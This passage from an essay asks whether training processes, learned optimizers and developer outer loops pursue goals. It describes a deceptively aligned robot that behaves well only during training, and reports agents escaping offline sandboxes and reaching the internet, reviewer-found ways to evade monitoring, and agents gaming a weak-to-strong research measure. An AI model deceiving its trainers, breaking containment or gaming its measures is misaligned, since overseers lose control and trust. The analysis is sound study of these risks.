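| The base optimizer is like a "regulator" whose actual goal is performance in deployment. | The developers want the model to do well in deployment. The update rule uses only its scores in training. |

The first three statements keep most of their meaning when restated. The last one is about the developers, because the update rule has no term for how the model performs after training.

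In the paper's example of deceptive alignment, the model is assumed to be an agent, but training just follows a fixed rule. The example can still sound like a contest between the two. A robot makes five attempts to cross a grid, and the first two are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, an update will give it the goal of reaching A, so it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training attempts, it can reach B in the other three. The robot is the only agent involved, unless the developers also take part. A footnote adds that a deceptive model wouldn't need to know that a base optimizer exists, only what pressure it is under.

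Popular accounts of evolution use similar language. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes evolution as "optimizing the fitness of animals", and the LessWrong entry *Optimization*, last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2026, refers to natural selection's "implicit preference" for better replicators. Stated without the word "preference", the claim is that variants that leave more copies become more common.

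### Is "base objective" harmless shorthand?

The best defence of the term "base objective" is that it names the criterion in the training program, and its definition doesn't require anything to have wants. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mainly to separate two problems. Outer alignment means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Replacing "base objective" with "loss" or "reward" wouldn't change the meaning of either definition.

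Turner objects that this vocabulary treats a reward function as a goal, when reward is something that changes a model. The objection seems weak against the definition of a base objective but stronger against the idea of inner alignment. For example, developers might give a robot extra reward for moving towards trash, only to help it learn faster. With perfect inner alignment, the robot would value moving towards trash for its own sake, and might carry trash away so that it could approach it again. The developers would prefer a robot that just wanted a clean room.

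This is a failure of outer alignment as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because the reward doesn't match what the developers want. But the developers have no reason to fix the mismatch if the extra reward speeds up training and the robot ends up wanting only a clean room.

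## What happens to the distinction when the learning algorithm is itself learned?

The distinction between base optimizer and mesa-optimizer describes a simple algorithm training a model that may contain an agent. It is harder to apply to meta-learning, where training produces a way of learning, such as an update rule that then trains other models or a model that keeps learning after its parameters stop changing.

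Hubinger and colleagues use the term "meta-optimizer" for a system whose task is to produce a good optimizer, and they leave this case aside. A mesa-optimizer optimizes because that helps with some other task, such as getting through a maze. The two cases differ in what the outer process scores, so the optimizers they produce could run the same algorithm.

### Update rules that come out of training

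The simplest learned update rule is gradient descent with a learned learning rate. Take the loss (w − 3)² again, with w starting at 0. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the learning rate, so two steps leave a loss of

9(1 − 2ε)⁴.

With ε at 0.1, the final loss is 3.69. An outer program can compute the slope of this loss with respect to ε (−36.9) and raise ε a little to reduce it. If it repeats this with small enough changes to ε, ε approaches 0.5, at which a single training step takes w straight to 3.

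Suppose somebody uses the finished rule on a steeper loss, 3(w − 3)². The loss rises from 27 to 108 to 432. The outer program selected ε because it led to a low loss, but the rule it produced only subtracts half the slope, whatever happens to the loss. If the outer program ran again on the new problem, it would lower ε towards 1/6.

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the whole update formula with a small neural network. The network takes the slope for one parameter, combines it with a memory of earlier slopes, and outputs the change to make. The same network handles every parameter of the model but keeps a separate memory for each. An outer program trained the network by running it on many problems, adding up the losses along the way, and using Adam to adjust the network to reduce the total.

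The learned rule beat Adam and other standard rules at training a small model to recognise handwritten digits, even when the researchers doubled the model's width or added a layer. But it failed when they changed the function that the model's units apply to their inputs.

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips to train a more general rule. Its inputs include the slopes, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. The rule was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks they tested, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

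The outer process scored VeLO only on the loss at the end of a run. As a result, the loss may level off or even rise partway through, and in the plotted runs it fell sharply just before the planned end. VeLO seems closer to planning than plain gradient descent, which never allows a higher loss for the sake of a later gain. But an outer process can favour temporary increases in loss without anything making a forecast, as population-based training did. VeLO also doesn't work out when the run will end, since, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, somebody has to give it the total number of steps.

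Metz and colleagues tried several ways of extending VeLO's runs past their planned end, on 620 tasks. The most successful was to give VeLO the new total number of steps. Simply letting it carry on gave the worst result in 52% of the experiments, and in the run they looked at closely, the loss tended to creep upwards. Something that wanted a low loss could at least have left the parameters alone. Treating a low loss at the planned end as VeLO's goal predicts its behaviour well up to that point, but poorly afterwards.

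We can see from the formula for gradient descent that it makes no use of later steps. People have to run experiments to learn such things about VeLO, and Metz and colleagues say that learned optimizers are often harder to understand than hand-designed ones. So we can't argue that a learned rule has no goals because it is only a simple formula, although the extended runs are some evidence that it has none.

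### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Researchers at Google DeepMind produced DiscoRL, an update rule for reinforcement learning, in a similar way (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The rule is a neural network that takes a policy's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the policy's action probabilities and predictions. Gradient descent then moves the policy's outputs closer to those targets. No one chose in advance what some of the predictions mean.

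The rule started out random. The researchers ran a large population of policies, each in its own environment and all using the same rule. They then estimated how changing the rule would affect the policies' rewards, and adjusted the rule to increase those rewards. Some of the policies' predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards, or how random the policy's later choices would be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a rule learned entirely in toy environments could train policies on Atari games, and that it developed its own substitute for the usual estimates of future reward.

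The 2025 rule matched or beat the best hand-designed ones on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used to discover it. The results were less favourable in a smaller test in *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), which trained new policies for 4 million steps on each of six games. Disco103, a version of DiscoRL discovered on 103 games, beat the hand-designed DQN on two of the six games and did worse on four. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because *GREMLIN*'s policies were small and read numbers instead of images, and the original Atari tests ran for 200 million steps.

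Gradient descent brings the policy's outputs closer to the targets, while the outer process changed the rule so that policies would earn more reward. Once discovery is over, nothing adjusts the rule to serve either objective.

Gaspard also used DiscoRL's procedure to discover a new rule on 16 games whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. Part of the reward was for matching the choices of one such network, which hardly anyone could want for its own sake. The new rule still did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games. On Space Invaders, policies trained with the untrained rule averaged 150. Three of the five policies trained with the new rule scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34. The rule had no way to restart a run that went badly.

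DiscoRL's update rule stays fixed while it trains a policy, even if the effects of actions change during training. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's total reward rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained policy with the untrained partner again, the pair did 0.12 worse than before any training, so the team's gain depended on what the partner had learned. They attribute this partly to updates that ignore how a change in the policy affects the partner's next update. When a model influences its own training data, ordinary retraining ignores that influence in much the same way.

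### Policies that learn with frozen parameters

In 2016 Yan Duan and colleagues described a method called RL², in which a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy that then learns quickly. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next. It also receives its last action and last reward as inputs. The slow algorithm trains the policy on many different tasks, with several attempts at each, and scores it on the total reward over all the attempts. After this training, the policy still improves as it practises a new task, even if its parameters stay frozen. Andrychowicz and colleagues trace the idea of networks that adapt with fixed parameters back to 1990.

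*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* uses a very small network of this kind, with one input for whether the last choice was rewarded and one each for a left and a right choice. These inputs are active for only one step after each choice, so the network can retain the information only by passing activity around its own connections. The networks in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* play a game with four options whose payoffs keep drifting, while the networks' parameters no longer change.

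For example, such a network could learn to play a game with two buttons, where the better button gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before each press, there is a 5% chance that they swap. After a long series of rewards from the left button, a player should be about 93% sure that left is still better for the next press. If that press gives no reward, the player's confidence in left should fall to 78%. Allowing for another possible swap, a second failure lowers it to 43%, so the player should now press right. No strategy gets more reward on average than this one, so a network with enough training on such games should come close to it. A frozen policy with no record of its rewards would keep pressing left.

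The slow algorithm selects a fast one that suits its training games, and the fast one may adapt badly to changes those games never contained. If the buttons never swapped during training, the best player would treat each reward as evidence for a button and each failure as equally strong evidence against it. If somebody then swapped the buttons after the player had pressed the better one a hundred times, it would take about a hundred more presses to undo that evidence.

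The network can also end up with something like an objective of its own. The slow algorithm uses the real reward, while the network reads a number at one of its inputs. The two coincide throughout training, as doors and red things did in the mazes. If somebody later rewired that input to show 1 for a failure and 0 for a reward, the frozen network would probably settle on the worse button.

These networks are an exception to Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that frozen policies generally aren't agents. If we run two copies of one frozen network, one where the left button is better and one where the right is, they will usually favour different buttons by the twentieth press. Unlike the thermostat with the reversed heater, a recurrent network trained with both kinds of heater could detect which kind it had and switch it off if it cooled the room.

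The network's choices, unlike an ordinary frozen policy's, depend on evidence about what its own actions lead to. This is true even if we treat the record of presses and rewards as just a longer input, to which the network always responds in the same way. Abel and colleagues would say that whether the network counts as adapting depends on the frame we choose.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

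Language models also learn from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent on such examples.

Suppose the input says that one sack weighs 5 kg and two weigh 10 kg, and asks about three. Gradient descent could start with a weight per sack of zero and take one step on half the squared error for both examples. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new value is

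0.2 × (1 × 5 + 2 × 10) = 5 kg,

so three sacks should weigh 15 kg. The layer reaches the same answer without ever storing a weight per sack. It multiplies each example's weight by its number of sacks, by the three sacks in the question, and by 0.2. The first example contributes 3 kg and the second 12.

The 0.2 is part of the frozen parameters, so the layer can't adjust it. If the examples were three sacks weighing 15 kg in total and four weighing 20 kg, the same step would give 25 kg per sack instead of the correct 5. Training would therefore tend to select a number that suits the usual examples.

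Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems like this and found that their predictions closely matched those of gradient descent. But Deqing Fu and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on similar problems behaved more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an ordinary language model, and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples. So transformers can learn to do gradient descent internally, but these studies don't establish that large language models do.

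A standard attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in its input, also works differently from the simplified one. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking a weighted average. An average of 5 and 10 can't be 15, so a single standard layer that averaged the two weights would get the question about sacks wrong. Real models combine many layers and aren't limited in this way.

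A model that only predicts weights from examples has no actions whose effects could change. In-context learning matters to the causal test when the model's input includes the results of its own actions, as when a language model runs a command and then reads the result.

### Nested Learning

Behrouz and colleagues argue that it is misleading to divide a system into a network and the algorithm that trains it. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) calls the two "fundamentally the same concepts" at different levels. In this account, each part of the system solves its own learning problem on its own stream of data, and the parts differ in how often they change. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while other parameters don't change after training. Training on a huge collection of text then counts as in-context learning with an extremely long context.

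Even gradient descent with momentum has two levels in this scheme. The program keeps a running total of past slopes and uses it to change the parameters. Behrouz and colleagues show that adding the latest slope to this total is itself a step of gradient descent, on an objective that favors totals aligned with that slope. They analyze a simplified form of attention the same way, and use the idea to design new update rules and a model called Hope, which modifies part of itself as it processes input.

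This doesn't show that momentum has a goal, because any addition can be written as gradient descent on some loss. When a shop's till adds £5 to the day's total, x, it takes one gradient descent step on the loss −5x, with a learning rate of 1.

An objective can also match a layer's behavior on one step but not on the next. For the simplified attention layer, Behrouz and colleagues use an objective that only rewards agreement with the examples and has no lowest point. In the sack example, this objective and the squared error both give 5 kg per sack. But if the input repeats both examples, the first objective raises the weight to 10 kg per sack, whereas gradient descent on the squared error would stay at 5. We need to see how the layer responds to more examples to tell which objective describes it better.

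Nested Learning makes it harder to treat the update rule as separate from a passive model it acts on. The gradients the rule uses depend on the model's current parameters, so the model helps produce the data for its own next update. This is a good reason to ask about the whole training process and not only the update rule. But we can still separate the parts, because Behrouz and colleagues order the levels by how often each part changes.

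### What stays fixed?

We can still tell the levels apart by holding some parts fixed and seeing what the rest does. In the two-button example, suppose somebody swaps the rewards.

| What stays fixed | What can still change | What happens after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's parameters, and it has no memory | Nothing | It keeps pressing the same button. |
| The policy's parameters, but it has a memory of its rewards | The activity inside the network | It can switch after a few presses if it has practised with swaps. |
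| The update rule | The policy's parameters | It can switch after more training. |
| The method that trains the update rule | The update rule | After many runs with swaps, new policies may learn to switch sooner. |

The last row needs something that improves the update rule. This can be a formula such as Adam, but it can also be people, or AI agents that run training experiments.

Sometimes both levels of learning change the same parameters. In a method called MAML, an outer process looks for starting parameters from which ordinary gradient descent learns new tasks quickly. Suppose two tasks have losses (w − 3)² and (w + 1)², and the model takes one gradient step on each task with a learning rate of 0.1. The best starting point is w = 1, which minimizes neither loss but leaves a loss of 2.56 on each task after the step. Starting at w = 3 would leave no loss on the first task and 10.24 on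 the second.

The inner process adjusts w to suit the current task, and the program resets w to the starting point before the next task. The outer process changes the starting point itself, using the losses that remain after the inner steps. Without this reset, there would be a single stream of changes to w, and it would be much less clear where one learner ended and the other began.

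## Do developers and their training loop together form a goal-pursuing system?

Developers can look at a finished model, dislike it and start again with a different loss, which gradient descent can't do. They usually also choose the update rule, the model, the data and the reward. So even if the training process alone doesn't pursue a goal, the developers and the process together might.

Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target is mainly about trained policies. One reply accepts that claim but points out that the researchers who design, tune and rerun reinforcement-learning methods do want reward maximized. Even so, a hand-written program that scores well on one Atari game would hardly interest them, because they want methods that earn high rewards on many different tasks. A high reward matters to them mostly as a sign that the method is good.

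Developers' preferences could also affect the policies. The developers of Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method, worked hard to make it earn high rewards in many environments, while other researchers only need a method good enough to produce policies they can study. According to the reply, a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would behave more like something that maximizes its reward. Turner thought that pressure from researchers was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

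### The outer loop

Developers start with a recipe, a combination of model, data, reward, update rule and settings such as the learning rate. They train a model with it, test the model on questions it wasn't trained on, and compare its scores with those of earlier models. Then they change something, perhaps the mix of data or a reward that the model has exploited, and train again from the beginning or from a saved version. The best recipe so far becomes the starting point for the next round.

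Developers can also change the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of its own staff, then paused access because the model failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The company used the failures to build new tests, worked on the model's behaviour over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

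Much of an outer loop could run without anyone pursuing a goal. Suppose a program tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the highest score. If all ten are equally good, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will on average score about 1.5 points more than a typical recipe, and the program will still keep it. A developer who wants a better model has a reason to train another model with the winning recipe, test it on new questions, and drop the recipe if the advantage disappears.

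### Selection among models and their recipes

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, describes the outer loop as selection acting on whole trained models. The paper treats each model as an organism and a single training run as that organism's development, not as selection. Developers copy models, fine-tune them, use them to train successors, or abandon them. A successor may inherit its parent's parameters, design, data or training recipe, usually with some changes, and models that do well on benchmarks and in use are more likely to have successors.

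Under certain assumptions, such a population follows the replicator equation with mutation added, so families of models that score above average become more common.

The benchmarks can favour abilities that the training loss barely rewards. For example, whether a long proof is valid may have little effect on which word comes next at most points in a text. A model can then have a low loss without telling valid proofs from invalid ones, but it will do badly on a benchmark that tests this. Dalla Riva also applied selection to a population of very small language models and found a weak but persistent push towards lower error.

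Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible for controlled populations of small language models than for commercial ones, and doesn't claim that commercial ones meet them. The comparison can still hold when engineers make deliberate changes, because those changes may only help the population reach the same result sooner. But it fails if engineers change what counts as success, or if a model's success depends heavily on which other models exist.

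Developers change what counts as success, as OpenAI did when it wrote new tests for its long-running model. Selection describes the outer loop well while developers leave the tests alone and keep whichever models score best, but less well when they replace a test because the models that pass it aren't the ones they wanted.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment without internet access and attacked systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber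 capability in the company's safety policy.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that that policy had committed the company to pausing development at this level. But the commitment may not have prompted the pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July, before OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might have critical capabilities.

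During and after the pause, OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs written by its models and extended its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also improved its reward models, which score other models' behaviour, to better detect and discourage unsafe actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

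On September 20, another agent got around its internet restrictions while training on a search task with an offline copy of the web. It found that it could still reach the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

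IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Because that assumption had turned out to be false, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

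To do this, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on October 1. OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers of its network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model.

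OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting system. The company now separates research, internal use and wider release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Frontier training runs have no internet connection. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop it.

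### What the pauses show about pursuit

These episodes show most of the marks of pursuit. The company wanted to keep models in training off the internet. When its first barriers failed, it tried different ones, and it used the agents' attacks to look for other weaknesses before another escape occurred. It also delayed its largest run because of what might happen later in that run, whereas gradient descent never holds back a step because of where later steps could lead. The company had also stated a belief about the model in its safety case, and it changed its plans when that belief proved false.

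A policy-gradient update, by contrast, would have made the agent more likely to ask such questions if the chatbot's answers had helped it earn a reward.

OpenAI's monitoring can now stop a job automatically when a model reaches the internet. That isn't enough to show that this part of the system has a purpose, since a fuse also stops a current. But after a fuse blows, somebody has to find the fault and decide whether to replace the wiring. In September, people did the equivalent work, with help from AI agents.

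The safeguards may still be inadequate. Kahn took the September escape as a sign that the August measures had been insufficient. Reuters reported in October that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't checked the fixes. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI is good at containing its models, but not that it is trying to.

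### Is a company one agent?

The goals might belong only to individual employees. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss when a group has goals of its own. They require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both. Even a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright, one of their examples, meets these conditions.

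A group has particular trouble keeping its views consistent, even if every member's views are consistent. Suppose three managers must decide whether to continue a pause. They agree that it should continue only if both the security gap may still be open and another escape would be serious.

| | The gap may still be open | An escape would be serious | Continue the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
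| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on every question, the group accepts both reasons for continuing the pause but votes to end it. List and Pettit proved that every procedure can produce inconsistencies like this if it works for any consistent set of individual views, treats members equally, and settles every question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question.

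A group can stay consistent by voting only on the first two questions and accepting whatever follows from the answers. In this case it would continue the pause, although two of its three members think it should end. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question can't always be worked out from its members' views on that question, and that a group organised to keep its views consistent over time can be an agent in its own right.

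OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy that the company said in August it would revise, sets out a procedure for such decisions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This procedure could keep the company's decisions consistent, but so could letting one executive decide everything, and then it would be simpler to attribute the goal to that executive. The published rules don't show how far the decisions in August and September depended on particular people.

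The more serious objection is that a company has several conflicting goals. OpenAI wants to build more capable models, release them and prevent them from causing harm. It says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Okasha's condition of unity of purpose would therefore be hard for a company to meet, as it is for a person.

But an agent can have conflicting goals if it has some way of choosing between them. A runner who wants to finish a marathon and avoid injury may stop when her knee hurts. The Preparedness Framework sets a similar limit. If a model in development reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A company that announced such rules but ignored them whenever they were expensive would be harder to describe as pursuing safety. The pauses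 are evidence that OpenAI sometimes accepts the expense, but its motive could have been fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

The wider population of models that Dalla Riva describes includes those of competing companies, which have no shared procedure for weighing evidence and deciding to stop. One company may pause while another continues, and successors of the second company's models may then become more common. Such a population isn't an agent by List and Pettit's conditions, even if every company in it is one.

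A company would be an agent even without its training runs, just as the plumber would be one without the rock. Training contributes something that the rock doesn't, because it finds parameters that no employee could have worked out. But people at OpenAI, not the training process, decided that an escape was unacceptable and changed the conditions for training, and the thermostat's designers played the same role.

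### When AI agents choose the experiments

AI systems now do some of this work too. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. A person supplies a first version, marks the parts that may change, and writes a program that scores the results. Gemini language models then propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, stores promising ones, and uses them as starting points for further proposals.

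AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve is built on Gemini, and it also shortened Gemini's training by 1% by making an operation used in that training 23% faster.

This combines selection with informed proposals. A language model can read an earlier program, work out why it is slow and suggest a fix, while the scoring program only ranks the programs it receives. If we replaced the language model with random edits, the loop would still keep any improvements, but it would find far fewer.

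Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and measures the loss on text that the model hasn't seen. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise undoes it. Karpathy left it running for about two days, and it tried around 700 changes, about 20 of which helped. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy chose the measure and wrote the agent's instructions, but the agent chose the individual experiments.

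In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the more open problem of how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. A method's score was the share of the gap between the two models that it recovered. For example, a method scores 0.75 if the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers but would get 80% after training on correct ones. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five more days they reached 0.97.

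Some of the agents also found ways around the problem. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak model and told the strong model to use that answer. In a programming task, another ran the code against tests to see which answers were right. Anthropic's researchers excluded these results because they wanted a method for cases where nobody can check the answers. When they tried the agents' best method on a larger model with the company's usual training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement.

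Agents like these bring planning into the training loop. They choose experiments for what the results may reveal, and a failed experiment can still help them choose the next one. In autoresearch, the update rule is still gradient descent, which lowers the loss one step at a time whether a person, an AI agent or a random process produced the latest version of the training code.

It is less clear whose goal the planning serves. Karpathy wanted a faster way to train a model, and the agent's experiments served that goal as long as the loss after five minutes was a good guide to it. The agents that bypassed the weak model did well on the measure but did not do what Anthropic's researchers intended. In the September escape, OpenAI had asked an agent to search an offline copy of the web, and the agent found a way to do this that the company had tried to rule out.

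We could test this by telling such an agent that its measure is faulty, for example because some of the test text has leaked into the training data. If it only wanted a good score, it would have no reason to stop using the leaked text. An agent that wanted what the researchers wanted would report the leak and ask for new test text, even though its scores would fall.

For now, people make the decisions that matter most for this question. They chose the measure in AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and Anthropic's experiment, and what the attacking agents at OpenAI should try to break. If AI agents chose the measures as well, they could direct training towards a goal that none of the developers had, because gradient descent would minimize whatever loss it was given.
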